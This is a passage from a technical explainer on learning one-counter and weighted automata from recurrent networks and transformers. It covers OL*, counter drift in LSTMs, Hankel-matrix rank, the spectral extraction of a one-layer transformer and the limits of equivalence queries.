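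An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* (2024), avoids this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. But its teacher must reveal even more, because it has to check that the hypothesis and the target hold the same counter value after every string. It may return a string that the hypothesis already classifies correctly if the counters differ on it. This stricter check takes much less computation. If two automata with at most K states fail it, a string of at most 2K⁵ symbols shows the failure, while the bound for ordinary equivalence is on the order of K²⁶. For K = 3, the bounds are 486 symbols and roughly 10¹². The active learner in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) uses the same two kinds of query.

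### Can a network report its counter?

Bruyère and colleagues tested their algorithm on random automata and on a program that validates JSON documents, and Mathew and colleagues tested theirs on random automata. Both had an actual counter to query, but a neural network has no variable labelled as a counter.

For brackets, the analyst can calculate the counter value without looking at the network, by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. This works whenever the symbols alone determine the counter, but it requires the analyst to assume in advance what the network counts. For aⁿbaⁿ, the analyst would have to guess when the counter changes direction.

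An LSTM with a clear counting cell comes closest to a gray box, although the analyst must first find the cell and its step size. Even then, drift can make the rounded count wrong. The cell from earlier adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. If the analyst divides its value by the average step of 0.985 and rounds, the reading is 98 after 98 a's but 100 after 99. No automaton whose counter changes by at most 1 per symbol can match that. Weiss and colleagues found no counting dimension in their GRUs, and a transformer that counts by averaging stores a proportion, which the analyst must multiply by the length to get the count.

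OL\*, the 2025 algorithm of Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, needs no counter values. It runs L\* until it has a DFA that is correct up to a certain length. The shortest string that reaches a state deep in this DFA contains a piece that can be repeated to visit a series of states whose counter values rise in equal steps. OL\* gives all the states in such a series the same colour, follows each symbol from all of them at once, and colours the states it reaches in the same way. The colours become states of the one-counter automaton. For brackets, all sufficiently deep levels get one colour.

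OL\* takes polynomial time, but it requires a teacher that always returns a shortest counterexample, and its polynomials are enormous. For a target with two states, the formula in the proof requires a DFA that is correct on strings of more than 10²⁷ symbols. A practical version would have to stop far earlier and would lose the guarantee.

The theory behind OL\* also implies that if two one-counter automata with at most m states agree on all strings up to a length polynomial in m, they agree on all strings. So if the analyst knew that the network was equivalent to such an automaton and knew a limit on its size, the network's behaviour on strings up to that length would determine its behaviour on longer ones.

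The drifting LSTM accepts aⁿ followed by about 99n/98 b's. A one-counter automaton can accept exactly this language if its states also count the a's modulo 98. But up to n = 48, the LSTM agrees with the three-state automaton for aⁿbⁿ. A learner that prefers small machines and is given only strings in that range will return the three-state automaton, which disagrees with the LSTM from n = 50 onward.

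### Weighted automata and Hankel rank

All the methods so far use yes-or-no answers. Most networks compute a number before they accept or reject, and a weighted automaton can model that number directly. It gives each state a starting weight and a final weight, and each transition a weight. To compute a string's value, it multiplies the weights of each path that reads the string, then adds the products. In an overview talk on extraction, Weiss (2021) lists several methods that produce weighted automata from recurrent networks, including one that combines L* with a division of the hidden space into regions.

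The theory rests on the Hankel matrix of a function f that gives each string a number. The matrix has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry is f(ps). It is an infinite L* table filled with numbers. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted automaton with d states can compute f if and only if this rank is at most d.

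Let f be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A corner of the matrix is:

| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix `)` | Suffix `))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| `(` | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| `((` | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These infinitely many rows are all different, so a learner that needs a state for each one would never finish. But each row is the one above it plus a row of 1s, so the rank is 2 and a weighted automaton with two states can compute f.

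The advantage disappears if the learner receives only accept or reject labels. The table for balanced brackets then has a single 1 in each of these rows, always in a different column. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank grows with every level of nesting. The rank also grows this way for a language model that gives every balanced string a positive probability and every other string zero.

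The non-regular behaviour returns when the analyst puts a threshold on the automaton's output. Accepting whenever f exceeds 1/2 gives the language of strings with more opening than closing brackets, which no DFA can recognize. The h/2 unit from earlier also has a Hankel matrix of finite rank, in this case 2, because h(uw) = h(w) + h(u)/2ᵏ, where k is the length of w. But with the threshold 1/√2, its language has infinitely many behavioural states.

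Weighted automata are less useful for verification than DFAs. An algorithm can decide whether two weighted automata with rational weights compute the same function. But safety checks often need to determine whether such an automaton gives any string a value above a given threshold, and computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide this in every case.

### From a one-layer transformer to a weighted automaton

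*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* applies this theory to attention. It converts a one-layer transformer without positional encodings into a weighted automaton in two steps. The first step rewrites the transformer as a recurrent network that reads the symbols in order and updates a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the values. The second step uses spectral learning to turn this network into a weighted automaton. It fills in the Hankel matrix for all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ symbols, finds the best rank-r approximation for a chosen r, and reads off an automaton with r states.

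Attention at the last position uses the last symbol's query, but the recurrent network already needs that query when it reads the first symbol. If another symbol arrives, the query may change, which makes the network's running totals wrong. This is easy to fix with one layer and no positional encodings, because the query depends only on the last symbol and the network can keep separate totals for each symbol that might come last. The fix doesn't work in deeper transformers, where the query also depends on the earlier symbols.

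A harder problem is that the Hankel matrix need not have finite rank. Consider the layer from earlier that averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Choose prefixes of lengths 1, 3, 5 and so on with one unclosed bracket, and balanced suffixes of lengths 0, 2, 4 and so on. Each entry is then 1 divided by the total length:

| Prefix length | Suffix length 0 | Suffix length 2 | Suffix length 4 |
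|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1/9 |

This is a Cauchy matrix, and no row is a weighted sum of the others, however large the table is. So no weighted automaton computes this layer's output exactly. Dividing by the length makes the rank infinite, but the output still has the same sign as f, which a two-state weighted automaton can compute.

The paper's guarantee allows for this by covering only strings of up to θ symbols, with an error that depends on how well a matrix of rank r approximates the true one. A few states may well be enough for short strings. The computation required grows exponentially with θ. For two brackets and θ = 10, the matrix has 2,047 rows and about 4 million entries. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The researchers say this is why they have not tried the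 method on real transformers, so there is no experimental evidence that it works on one.

The statistical test that comes with the reduction also needs a correction. It is supposed to accept whenever the model and the automaton differ by less than ε, and to reject whenever they differ by more. No test with a fixed number of samples can do this reliably, because it can't distinguish a difference slightly below ε from one slightly above. A workable test would need two separate thresholds, accepting below the lower one and rejecting above the higher one.

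### Choosing the wrong kind of machine

The languages that LSTMs can recognize with saturated counters don't line up with any of these learners:

| Language | Visibly pushdown grammar | One-counter automaton | LSTM with saturated gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | yes | yes | yes |
| aⁿbaⁿ | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-2 | yes | no | no |
| Two Dyck-1 languages mixed | no | no | yes |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | no | no | yes |

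Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), who helped develop the tree method for recurrent networks, point out in a discussion of their paper that the language of palindromes is also outside the visibly pushdown class.

A learner for a richer class than finite automata can still keep adding states if the network's language lies outside that class. Suppose that a network keeps separate counts of round and square brackets, and an analyst applies a visibly pushdown learner to it. Among strings made of round opening brackets, then square opening, round closing and square closing brackets, the network accepts only those in which the opening and closing counts match for each type. No context-free grammar generates exactly this set, so every hypothesis is wrong on some string, and a learner whose teacher answers correctly keeps adding states, as L* does on a single counter.

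A learner can also stop with a machine of the wrong class, as the older tree method did when it returned a two-state machine for the bracket transformer. An analyst can reduce this risk by testing the finished machine on strings that its class excludes, such as unbalanced strings for a visibly pushdown grammar.

The analyst also cannot simply choose a class large enough for every network. A machine with two counters whose updates may depend on its state can carry out any computation, one step per input symbol, and accept once the computation halts. Deciding whether such a machine accepts at least one string would therefore require solving the halting problem. So no teacher can answer every equivalence query for these machines, even with full descriptions of the two machines being compared.
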